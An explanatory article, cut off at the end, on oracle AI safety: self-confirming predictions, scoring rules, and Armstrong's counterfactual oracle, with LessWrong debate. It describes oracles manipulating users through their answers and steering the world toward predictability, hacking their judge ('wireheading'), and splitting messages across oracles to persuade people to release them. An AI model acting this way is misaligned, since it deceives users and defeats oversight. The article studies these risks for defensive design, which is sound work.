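# Can an oracle AI be safe? Self-confirming predictions and counterfactual oracles

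## How a prediction can change what it predicts

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. An agent AI can also take actions of its own, such as sending email or running programs. With an oracle, people read the answer and decide for themselves what to do. Researchers proposed the design as a safer way to use a very powerful system, since a machine with faulty goals should do less harm if it cannot act on them.

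Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined the idea of an oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They reasoned that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future, possibly towards flawed goals, and that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. Controlling an oracle was a narrower problem. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

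Part of the danger comes from people acting on an oracle's answers, because acting on a prediction may change the future it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warned that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating their users through their answers. As a remedy, Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists the underlying problem among the basic difficulties with oracles.

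A performative prediction is one that affects the outcome it predicts, whether or not it makes itself true. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke had already raised the concern for oracles. Human forecasts can be performative too. Moore's Law began as an observation about the growth of computer chips and became a schedule that chip makers felt they had to keep. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

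A forecast can have this effect even when it is not well founded. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. For some players, the AI predicted two boxes every time. Those players began to take two boxes more often, so the predictions became more accurate even though the AI had not improved. When the AI always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly level.

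### The perverse donor

A self-confirming prediction is one that is correct once somebody has announced it. It is also called a "fixed point" or a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Armstrong illustrates the idea with a perverse donor who is willing to give your cause anything up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the size of the gift. If you predict £P, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for £(P−1).

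If you predict £1,000,000, you receive £999,999, and if you then predict £999,999, you receive £999,998. The only accurate prediction is £0, and then you receive nothing. If a perversely generous donor instead writes a cheque for £(P+1), up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque, or on whether the donor changes the predicted amount by a pound or a penny. An oracle that learned from its errors with such a donor would end up at a figure set by the feedback between forecast and gift, not by how generous the donor was to begin with.

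Armstrong grants that real donors rarely behave like this. People usually have reasons for their plans that a forecast does not change, and when a forecast does decide the result, it was often going to be close anyway. He sees more danger in predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company that makes a hundred thousand dollars a year asks a capable AI for next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some ruinous problem and closes the firm, so profit is zero, as predicted. If the AI had answered ten million, the owner might have searched the company's projects for the one gamble that could pay that much, cancelled the rest and put all the money into it. Either forecast could come true, and nobody could have worked out which one would from the company's records.

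### When a self-confirming prediction exists

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. In the first half of the twentieth century, it contributed to a debate over whether a public prediction of a social event could ever be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, argued that it could in principle. Suppose P is a published price forecast and R(P) is the price that results once suppliers have read it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct forecast exists if the variables are bounded and the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

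When the prediction is a single probability, we can plot the resulting chance against the announced chance, both running from 0 to 1. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announced chance equals the resulting chance.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster may never find the correct value, even where one exists, because this requires knowing the whole response R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

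If the outcome changes abruptly as the prediction changes, there may be no correct prediction. For example, if the generous donor pays £(P+1) to anyone who predicts £P, but nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, every prediction is wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid-19 example. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, the authorities impose social distancing and the outbreak stays small. Otherwise, they do nothing and the outbreak is large. No single probability can be right, but the forecaster can give two correct conditional forecasts, a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it. Both hold whatever the authorities do after reading them.

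### What a reward for accuracy pays for

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster, human or machine, a reason to report its true belief. The forecaster's reward is highest, on average, when it does so, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One such rule penalises the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a chance of 0.35 whatever anyone announces, the expected penalty for announcing p is 0.35(1−p)² + 0.65p². This is smallest at p = 0.35, so a forecaster that believes the chance is 0.35 does best to announce 0.35.

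In an imaginary case where the proviso fails, a town asks an oracle how likely it is that the petrol stations will run dry next week. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 0.35. If it announces a probability p, drivers fill their tanks early or put it off depending on p, and the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5p.

An oracle that ignored its own influence would announce 0.35, and the chance would then be 0.375. If it announced 0.375 instead, the chance would be 0.3875. Each such correction halves the announcement's distance from 0.4. Only 0.4 is self-confirming, because announcing it makes the chance 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

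An oracle that takes its influence into account and minimises its expected penalty instead announces that a shortage is impossible (p = 0), and the chance of one is then 0.2. If q is the chance of a shortage after the announcement, the expected squared error is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which simplifies to q − 2pq + p². Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.5p cancels the squared terms and leaves 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0.

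The expected penalty is also the sum of (p−q)², which comes from a false report, and q(1−q), which comes from the event's uncertainty.

| Announced p | Resulting chance q | False report, (p−q)² | Uncertainty, q(1−q) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.001 | 0.234 | 0.235 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.300 |

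Announcing 0 adds 0.04 to the forecaster's penalty because the report is false, but it removes twice that by making the week easier to predict. A different scoring rule changes the figures but doesn't remove the problem. The logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the standard training objective of large language models, imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who announces 0 and turns out wrong. Under that rule, the best-scoring announcement in the petrol case is about 0.18, and the resulting chance is about 0.29.

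This example is typical. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied strictly proper scoring rules, under which only an honest report gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. They proved that for every such rule, there are situations with exactly one self-confirming answer in which some other answer scores better. They also showed that if the world's response to a forecast is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no self-confirming answer short of certainty scores best.

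For an event that either happens or does not, one equation shows why. Let f(p) be the chance that results from announcing p, and let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who announces p when the chance really is p. For the squared penalty, G(p) = −p(1−p), which is lowest at one half and rises towards certainty on both sides. Let g be the slope of G. At any best-scoring announcement strictly between 0 and 1,

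p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p),

where the dashes stand for slopes. The left side is the size of the false report. It is zero only if a small change in the announcement has no effect on the outcome, or if G happens to be flat at that very point. Otherwise the forecaster gains a little by shading the report, since the loss in honesty is at first smaller than the gain from moving the outcome.

The equation also suggests a partial remedy, which is to use a scoring rule for which g grows exponentially, as e to the power Kp. The ratio g/g′ is then 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error in the report as small as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues used this to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the world, a scoring rule can be chosen to bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one. But the rewards under such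 a rule are very uneven. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the chance is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect.

The fix does not work when there are more than two possible outcomes, because some error then remains under any proper scoring rule. When the prediction only weakly influences the outcome, this unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. This result matters more than the one for two outcomes, because most questions worth asking a powerful oracle have many possible answers.

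The four researchers ran simulations with the squared penalty and simple linear responses, and found that errors greater than 5 to 10% were common. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones was 0.100, and in a quarter of the cases it was above 0.138. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly a real oracle's answers would affect real events. But in the two-outcome simulations, fairly large errors appeared even where the forecaster had little influence.

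### False reports and steering

In the petrol case the oracle gives a false answer and also pushes the world towards a more predictable week. One fault can occur without the other, and fixing the first may leave the second in place.

A bank run, another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, shows the difference. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In their model, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming, so an AI that announces any of them has told the truth. But the expected squared error is 0.24 at 0.6 and only 0.09 at the other two, so a reward for accuracy favours 0.1 and 0.9, and at 0.9 a run is likely. The exponential rule that nearly eliminates false reports does no better here. Under that rule, 0.9 scores highest if the run is listed as the first of the two outcomes and 0.1 scores highest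 if it is listed second, so the order in which someone lists the outcomes would determine which prediction the AI is rewarded most for, and therefore how likely a run is.

Repeated correction instead takes the current chance of a run as given at each step and adjusts the announced prediction to match. In the bank example, it settles at 0.1 from any starting prediction below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any above. The final prediction matches the chance of a run after it is announced, and it was not chosen by searching for a higher score. For these reasons, the four researchers suggest that an AI built on such a procedure could be safer, though it can still settle on the prediction that makes a run likely.

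Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that designers should worry more about how an oracle selects its answer than about its influence as such, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. When several answers would each come true, "choosing among them is an act", and a capable system could distort whatever rule it uses to choose.

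How bad the chosen outcome might be depends on what the system can bring about. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the 2023 proofs, note that ordinary life is fairly chaotic, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. Such a world would be an extreme result of the same incentive that lowers the petrol forecast to 0. The incentive is dangerous only if the oracle takes the effects of its answers into account when choosing them, and it is disputed whether training for accuracy produces such a system.

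## The case for an oracle rewarded only for answers nobody reads

An oracle gains by steering events only because its answers influence the events that determine its score. In the petrol town, announcing 0 would gain the oracle nothing if no driver heard it. Designers therefore score a counterfactual oracle only on answers that nobody reads, and people use its other answers.

### Earlier versions of the idea

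In 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, mentioned a proposed remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts. People would ask the oracle for a prediction that would be accurate if a random event caused it to be discarded. The commenter also saw a weakness in this remedy, because the system would know that somebody was going to ask a later copy of it the same question.

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar scheme while working on a different problem, the human time needed to supervise machines that make many decisions quickly. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a system that flips a heavily biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, which happens perhaps 0.001% of the time, the system consults a person. In either case it predicts what the person would say if consulted,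 and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times, so the overseer could think about each case at length. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* page lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the idea.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why training cases should be chosen after the system has decided what to do. Engineers usually collect and label data, train a system on it and then release the system, which may meet cases that differ from those it trained on. Under counterfactual oversight, any case may turn out to be a training case. As long as the system cannot predict which ones will be, it cannot notice any difference between training cases and the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases carries over to the others.

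Armstrong applied the same device to manipulation. *An oracle standard trick* (2015) advises designers to pass an oracle's output through a random process by default, so that the oracle acts as if nobody will read its message. Armstrong stressed that this requires no false belief. The oracle may know that people will probably read the answer, but its reward does not depend on what happens when they do. In *Three Oracle designs* (2016), Armstrong made public a draft that called the design the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and concluded that it would still work with slight imperfections in its construction.

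### How the reward works

Armstrong and his co-author gave the full design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which they posted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Suppose Alice wants to know a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year.

1. Alice asks the question, and the oracle stores its answer, o, where nobody can see it.
2. A random device decides whether an "erasure", E, takes place. The chance might be 1 in 100.
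3. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle the reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero, its episode ends, and Alice reads the answer.

In symbols, the reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. If S is minus the squared error, the oracle's expected reward is

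−P(E) × [(o − E(F | E))² + Var(F | E)].

Here P(E) is the chance of an erasure, E(F | E) is the expected value of F if there is one, and Var(F | E) is the variance of F in that case. The answer o appears only in the first term inside the brackets, and it cannot change the other quantities because they describe a world in which nobody has read it. The oracle therefore does best to announce o = E(F | E), its honest estimate of what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

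Uncertainty still increases a counterfactual oracle's expected penalty, but the oracle can no longer use its answer to reduce that uncertainty. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device that decides whether its answer is erased. Under the squared penalty, a scored answer nearly always incurs some penalty and an unscored one incurs none, so an oracle that could influence the device would do best to prevent erasures.

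In the petrol town, a counterfactual oracle announces 0.35, the chance of a shortage when nobody hears a forecast. That forecast is slightly too low once people have read it. When asked about the perverse donor, the oracle predicts £1,000,000, the size of the original cheque, and you receive £999,999 instead of nothing.

The argument applies however capable the oracle is. A more capable oracle would estimate E(F | E) more accurately, but it would gain no more from manipulating Alice than a simple one would. Armstrong and his co-author therefore propose the design for every level of ability up to superintelligence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than "factual" ones, which predict what will happen when people read the answer.

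### What has to hold

The argument depends on an automatic judge that the oracle cannot manipulate. Such a judge is easiest to imagine when the question has a numerical answer that somebody will publish anyway, because a program then only has to compare the oracle's number with the published one.

The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle maximises only its score on the present question. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. In this scenario, Alice eventually reads the message however common erasures are, and the oracle can then collect unlimited reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before Alice reads anything, so an oracle that maximises its reward for that episode gains nothing from what she does next. Since people choose the reward, they can define it this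 way and train the oracle in separate episodes. Critics have strongly questioned whether training would produce such a system and whether the judge would withstand a very capable one.

Finally, Alice must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle. Suppose the petrol town does this and reads the second oracle's forecast of 0.35. The chance of a shortage is then 0.375, so the first oracle's hidden answer has to match that figure. If the town keeps asking until it can read an answer, every oracle in the series has to predict the chance of a shortage in a town that has read a forecast. If the oracles are identical, the only consistent answer is 0.4, the self-confirming one. And if each oracle reasons that the others will answer exactly as it does, the original incentive returns in full, and they all score best by announcing 0.

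Another reader of the announcement asked why the oracle could not assume that all later answers would also be erased. Armstrong answered that the oracle's predictions would then describe a very improbable world in which Alice was very frustrated. With an erasure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. Armstrong preferred to limit repeat questions.

The same difficulty could arise even if nobody asks twice. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post about the design imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. When one group's answer is erased, the others' answers may still be public and moving prices. The oracles could then learn from each other's influence, unless the groups agreed to share one random device and erase their answers together.

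### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and his co-author tried the design on 26 imaginary companies. The companies' profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody reads the forecasts. If people read a forecast of o for a company that would otherwise earn P, its profit becomes 0.7P + 0.6o.

In the example of the company that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. When people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle scored on the forecasts people read would have a reason to announce 10.5, of which 6.3 would come from the forecast's own influence and 4.2 from the company's prospects.

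During the experiment, the error on hidden answers fell to zero but the error on read answers did not. More training cannot remove the second error, because the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and reading the answer changes what happens. In this model, every company earns 30% more than the forecast people read. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, so an investor could use them to pick the best one. That depends on the forecasts affecting all the companies in the same way, which real forecasts may not do.

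### An oracle with a short list of answers

Some questions make no sense if nobody reads the answer. If Alice plans to fund whichever of several research projects the oracle says is most likely to succeed, erasing the answer leaves her with no funded project to judge. For such cases the 2017 paper proposes the low-bandwidth oracle. People read its answers and reward it for the results, but it may only choose from a short list of answers they have already judged safe. Alice could fund the project it picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

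A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a short list, which limits how much it can say and so how elaborate a manipulation it can attempt. But it can still influence events through its choice. It is least suited to questions where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, because the oracle is then choosing the outcome rather than predicting it.

Using several such oracles can undo this protection. Suppose Alice is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but her question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. She could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but some 10-bit messages may be dangerous even if every 5-bit message is safe. If she can only check the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that persuades her to release both oracles. She can prevent this by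 checking the first half, then rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before she starts the second, but only if she can check each half separately.

### Four oracles in one toy world

In 2019 Armstrong compared the designs in a simulation. On each turn, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces a number y, whose average and spread both depend on x. The oracle's penalty is the squared difference between x and y. Two predictions, −2 and 4, are self-confirming, but outcomes vary far more at 4. Armstrong also placed a "wireheading" answer close to 2.5, which brings the error to zero by hacking the set-up or tricking the people involved.

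Armstrong's "deluded" oracle ignores its own influence on outcomes, so it has no incentive to steer them, but its predictions can still drift far from where they began. It starts with a random number and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns each, its prediction ended at 4 in 69.3% of runs and stuck at the lower limit of −5 in the other 30.7%. Its error was larger after it had settled than while it was still learning.

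The low-bandwidth oracle could choose from only 11 whole numbers. It spent 1,000 turns trying them and then kept to whichever had done best, which was −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the rest. The high-bandwidth oracle used the same method but could choose any of 101 values, spaced a tenth apart. It found the cheating answer at 2.5 and announced nothing else from then on. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided cheating only because the list it was given did not include 2.5.

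Armstrong gave the counterfactual oracle a 1-in-10 chance each turn of having its answer erased and replaced with 0. Like the deluded oracle, it averaged past outcomes, but only those from erasure turns. Its answer soon settled at 1, the average outcome when the world receives a 0. It had no incentive to announce 2.5, because the world never received its answer on erasure turns.

| Oracle | Where it settles | Expected squared error when people read the answer |
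|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 or −5 | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 |

Armstrong wrote that the counterfactual oracle's loss falls to zero, but this leaves out the noise in the outcomes, which has a variance of 1, so the expected squared error on hidden answers is 1. When people read the answer 1, the average outcome moves to 2, which raises the expected squared error to 2. The low-bandwidth oracle is more accurate on this measure, although its accuracy comes partly from choosing which outcome its answer brings about.

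The most instructive comparison is between the deluded and counterfactual oracles, because they learn by the same rule and differ only in which outcomes they learn from. But Armstrong wrote each oracle's procedure by hand, so the simulation shows what happens if a system learns in these ways, not whether a large trained model would do so.

### Prediction without a reward

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward function, or whether a program that predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a sequence predictor is enough. The oracle receives a history of past observations and predictions and predicts the next observation. Whenever people erase a prediction, they add a special marker to the history. To get a counterfactual answer, they add the marker and have the oracle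 make its best prediction from that history, as if an erasure were certain.

If no information leaks out, the next observation after an erasure has the same probability whatever the oracle predicted. The answer then describes what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. Without the marker, the oracle has to find a self-confirming prediction, and Armstrong points out that we would have little idea what that prediction would be unless we understood the world very well.

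The difference between the predictions with and without the marker is a measure of how manipulative the ordinary prediction might be. In the petrol town, the prediction is 0.35 with the marker and 0.4 without it. For the company that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, the predictions are 6 and 10.5, which is a much stronger warning. Someone in the 2012 LessWrong thread had suggested a similar check, in which the oracle would work out the future with and without its own involvement and attach a warning if the two differed by more than some threshold.

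The measure is limited because, when several forecasts are self-confirming, as in the bank example, the gap depends on which one the oracle settles on. If the chance of a run would have been 0.1 with no forecast, an oracle that settles on 0.1 shows no gap, even though announcing 0.9 would have made a run likely.

Armstrong also extended the method to an AI that takes actions. The AI's designers name the routes by which it must not influence events, such as a person pressing an off switch. The AI then chooses its action as if everything on those routes would happen as it would under a harmless default action. The counterfactual oracle is the special case in which the only forbidden route is people reading the prediction.

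### The design as ordinary machine learning

Dai (2019) describes the design in standard machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model until its outputs match a set of correct answers, called labels. For a counterfactual oracle, the labels must come from a process that the oracle's output cannot affect. The output therefore stays hidden until the program compares it with the label, though people may read the question to produce the label.

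The learning also has to be "online", meaning it continues while people use the oracle, so that the oracle can adjust as the world changes. The oracle might perform very badly while it adjusts. Finally, the designers pick training episodes at random after the oracle has answered. On this reading, Armstrong's "erasure" is the selection of the current episode for training.

This makes the proposal look much less exotic. A company that regularly retrained a forecasting model on the outcomes that followed its published forecasts would have something close to Armstrong's deluded oracle. The company could make it a counterfactual oracle by withholding a random sample of forecasts and retraining only on the outcomes for that sample. But Dai thought Armstrong and his co-author overstated their case in calling their two designs "both safe and useful", and listed several dangers that hiding the answers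 does not remove.

Michaël Trazzi, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the oracle would learn properly. If erasures are rare, nearly all of its rewards are zeros that have nothing to do with the quality of its answers. Learning would be very slow, and the zeros might mislead the oracle so badly that it never learned the task. Under the squared penalty, zero is the best possible reward, so an answer that was never scored would look perfect. Trazzi also worried that an oracle trying out answers at random might, before it had learned anything useful, produce a message that persuades people to release it. Another commenter thought the probability of producing such a message by chance was infinitesimal.

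Dai asked why the oracle should receive zeros at all, when the program could skip the learning step on unscored episodes. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem, but argued that training a model in isolation and then using it with learning switched off was not new. Dai suggested training the oracle until it was useful and then letting it keep learning from hidden answers. Dai said the new element was that nobody would see an answer the oracle would learn from until the episode was over. Armstrong's simulated oracle learned in much the same way. It ignored the 90% of turns on which the world received its answer, and still converged quickly.

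## Whether a trained predictor would try to steer the world

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by steering people if its only aim is a high score on the present question and it cannot tamper with that score. Designers choose how to score the oracle, but they do not write its aims directly. They adjust a model until its answers score well, and models with different aims may give the same good answers. Critics doubted that training would produce a model with only that aim, or that any judge could withstand a model with other aims.

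### The judge and the box

In a comment on Dai's 2019 post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the automatic judge is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. The oracle might find a way to influence the judge, or the events that supply the correct answer. Turner thought making the judge very hard to hack would bring back the problem of building a box that can hold a superintelligence, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". During scored episodes, the design protects Alice from manipulation by replacing her with a machine, but nobody may look at a scored answer, so nobody would notice if it contained an attack on that machine.

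Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller when a program merely stores the oracle's answer and measures its distance from the correct one. Christiano gave a different reply, arguing that gradient descent, the method engineers use to train most models, does not push a model towards hacking its judge. Gradient descent changes each of a model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced its error on the latest example. An oracle that hacked its way to a perfect score would escape further changes, but so would a model that interfered with its training in any other way. Christiano therefore saw the risk as a question of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective its designers trained it on rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

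Dai then compared two models that training might produce. One tries to minimise the true distance between its answer and the correct one, while the other tries to minimise the number the judge reports. They give identical answers as long as no hacking occurs, so engineers might have to look inside them to tell them apart. Dai soon realised even the model that minimises the true distance could be dangerous, because in the petrol town it could forecast a shortage and then break out of its box to empty the pumps.

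A safe oracle would have to minimise its true error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even if it had some. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". The post had said that reward hacking and self-confirming predictions could not happen with a secure judge, but Dai later added a note to it recording a change of mind.

### Problems that hiding the answers leaves in place

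Dai's list of unsolved problems included inner alignment and three others that could arise even if the oracle pursued exactly the objective its designers intended.

An oracle might come to believe it is probably in a simulation whose operators will at some point change which answers count as correct. It would then give the answers it expected them to reward. An oracle on the real Earth that reasoned the same way would give the same answers, which might help somebody take over the world.

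A hostile party on Earth, such as an unfriendly government or another AI, could have a similar effect. If the oracle predicts that this party will gain control of its training signal, the best-scoring answer may serve the hostile party instead of the person who asked.

Random erasure does not help in either case. The oracle answers before the random device decides whether anybody will read the answer, so bad behaviour carries over from scored cases to unscored ones just as good behaviour does. With an erasure rate of 1 in 100, Alice reads 99% of the answers meant for a corrupted judge.

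Dai also worried that an oracle that cannot predict people exactly might approximate them with something that reasons like a human but has different values. None of these problems is specific to counterfactual oracles, but Dai thought they made it "wrong or misleading" to call Armstrong's designs safe.

The simulation scenario depends on the oracle giving a lot of weight to a very speculative hypothesis. Capture by a hostile party requires only that somebody can alter the records used for scoring, and they have more opportunity to do so when a question takes ten years to resolve than when it takes a week.

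### Success in later episodes

A commenter called Ofer argued that training could favour far-sighted models even if each score covered only one episode. Ofer imagined an algorithm that randomises all of a model's internal numbers whenever the model fails an episode, and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. The algorithm uses only the current episode's result, but after a very long run it will probably have produced a model that keeps succeeding, possibly by using its answers to make later episodes easier.

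Suppose an honest model succeeds in 90% of episodes and a steering model succeeds in 99.9%. The honest model lasts 10 episodes on average and the steering model lasts 1,000. Even if only one random draw in a hundred produces a steering model and the rest produce honest ones, a steering model will be in place about half the time.

Dai pointed out that gradient descent instead computes each change from the error in a single episode, so it moves the model away from any behaviour that makes the present answer worse for the sake of later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep successful models and discard the rest. In November 2019, Ofer added a note withdrawing the argument as it applied to commonly used learning algorithms, and credited the researcher Abram Demski with showing the mistake.

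The choice of learning method would matter in the petrol town even if every forecast were public. Gradient descent treats each week's outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, so the forecast settles on average at 0.4, the self-confirming answer. A method that tries different forecasts and keeps the best-scoring one ends up at 0. Evolutionary algorithms search this way, and so do many forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for the results of its outputs.

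Christiano did not consider Ofer's algorithm episodic, because it optimises performance over the whole run. Dai asked how anyone could tell, given that the algorithm's decisions depend only on the current episode. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a model that acts to gain rewards in later episodes. Ofer's algorithm clearly is, because any model that lasts must have done well in later episodes. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best performance within each episode.

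Evan Hubinger, who studies how trained models can acquire goals of their own, agreed that some methods directly reward far-sightedness. One example is population-based training, in which engineers train many models side by side and copy the most successful. But he thought ordinary training could also produce far-sighted models, because they may be simpler and so easier for training to find.

Dai doubted this, arguing that if an internal number controlled how far ahead a model looked, gradient descent should keep reducing it until the model cared only about the present episode. Hubinger replied that current reinforcement learning teaches models to value later steps within an episode but not how to value later episodes. He argued that when the boundary between episodes is blurred, as in the real world, the natural extension is to keep caring about what happens after it. Dai answered that a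 counterfactual oracle need not have any steps within an episode, but conceded that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general.

Dai's reply is strong for an oracle trained only to give one answer per episode, because its training contains no later steps to optimize for. The reply is weaker if engineers first train a model on long tasks and then turn it into an oracle.

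Ofer suggested a further danger, which arises even if an oracle cares only about the present episode. Such an oracle might arrange for people to run many copies of it under conditions that guarantee a perfect score. It would do this because the present run might be one of those copies, even though it doesn't care about the others. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared there, which makes it another inner alignment problem, and Ofer accepted this.

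### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019) is about a machine that a company trains to predict as accurately as possible. In *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020), Nuño Sempere lists self-fulfilling prophecies and a push towards a more predictable world among the problems the story describes.

Demski's characters disagree about how these problems would arise. An intern points out that the machine's answers will shape events, so several predictions may be self-confirming and the machine will somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine towards what it should have said last time, so it may never reach a self-confirming prediction and could keep cycling through different predictions instead.

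An economist compares the model to a prediction market, in which traders profit by improving on the current forecast. The model's parts would compete for influence in a similar way. A trader who can bring about an event that nobody else expects can profit by betting on it, so parts of the model might come to favour predictions that are surprising and self-confirming.

Demski was much less sure of these arguments than the characters are. In a follow-up two days later, Demski agreed with Hubinger that the characters discuss only where training would end up, not which kinds of model it tends to find along the way.

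John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) argues that a predictor would not seek self-confirming answers by default. Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the article would make investors sell, and so looks for a forecast that would come true even after people had read it. A predictor that learns about itself only as one more object in its data has no reason to take this extra step, and it cannot use its own answer as evidence while it is still working that answer out. If it tried to simulate itself in detail, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end.

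Hubinger replied that a model with both a procedure for making predictions and a separate description of that procedure would be needlessly complicated, and that training should merge the two because it favours simpler models. Maxwell answered that most training data has nothing to do with the model, and that a model has to learn about itself from observation, as it learns about anything else. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, agreed with Maxwell about models that learn from a fixed set of data, but expected a model that kept learning from the results of its public predictions to find self-confirming forecasts. Maxwell thought such training was closer to reinforcement learning.

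Maxwell had offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong. One commenter described a predictor that believes a box always makes whichever self-confirming prediction leads to the most paperclips. The predictor doesn't realise that it is the box. To predict the box's output, it works out which self-confirming answer would produce the most paperclips. It then gives that answer, which makes its belief about the box true.

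Another commenter showed that a predictor can drift towards a self-confirming answer without any model of itself. Suppose A happens 99% of the time when the predictor predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The predictor learns how often A occurs and predicts A at that rate. If it predicts A in a fraction a of cases, A occurs in only 0.99a of all cases, so it lowers its rate to match, and the rate keeps falling until it always predicts B.

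A month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell described three exceptions to the original argument:

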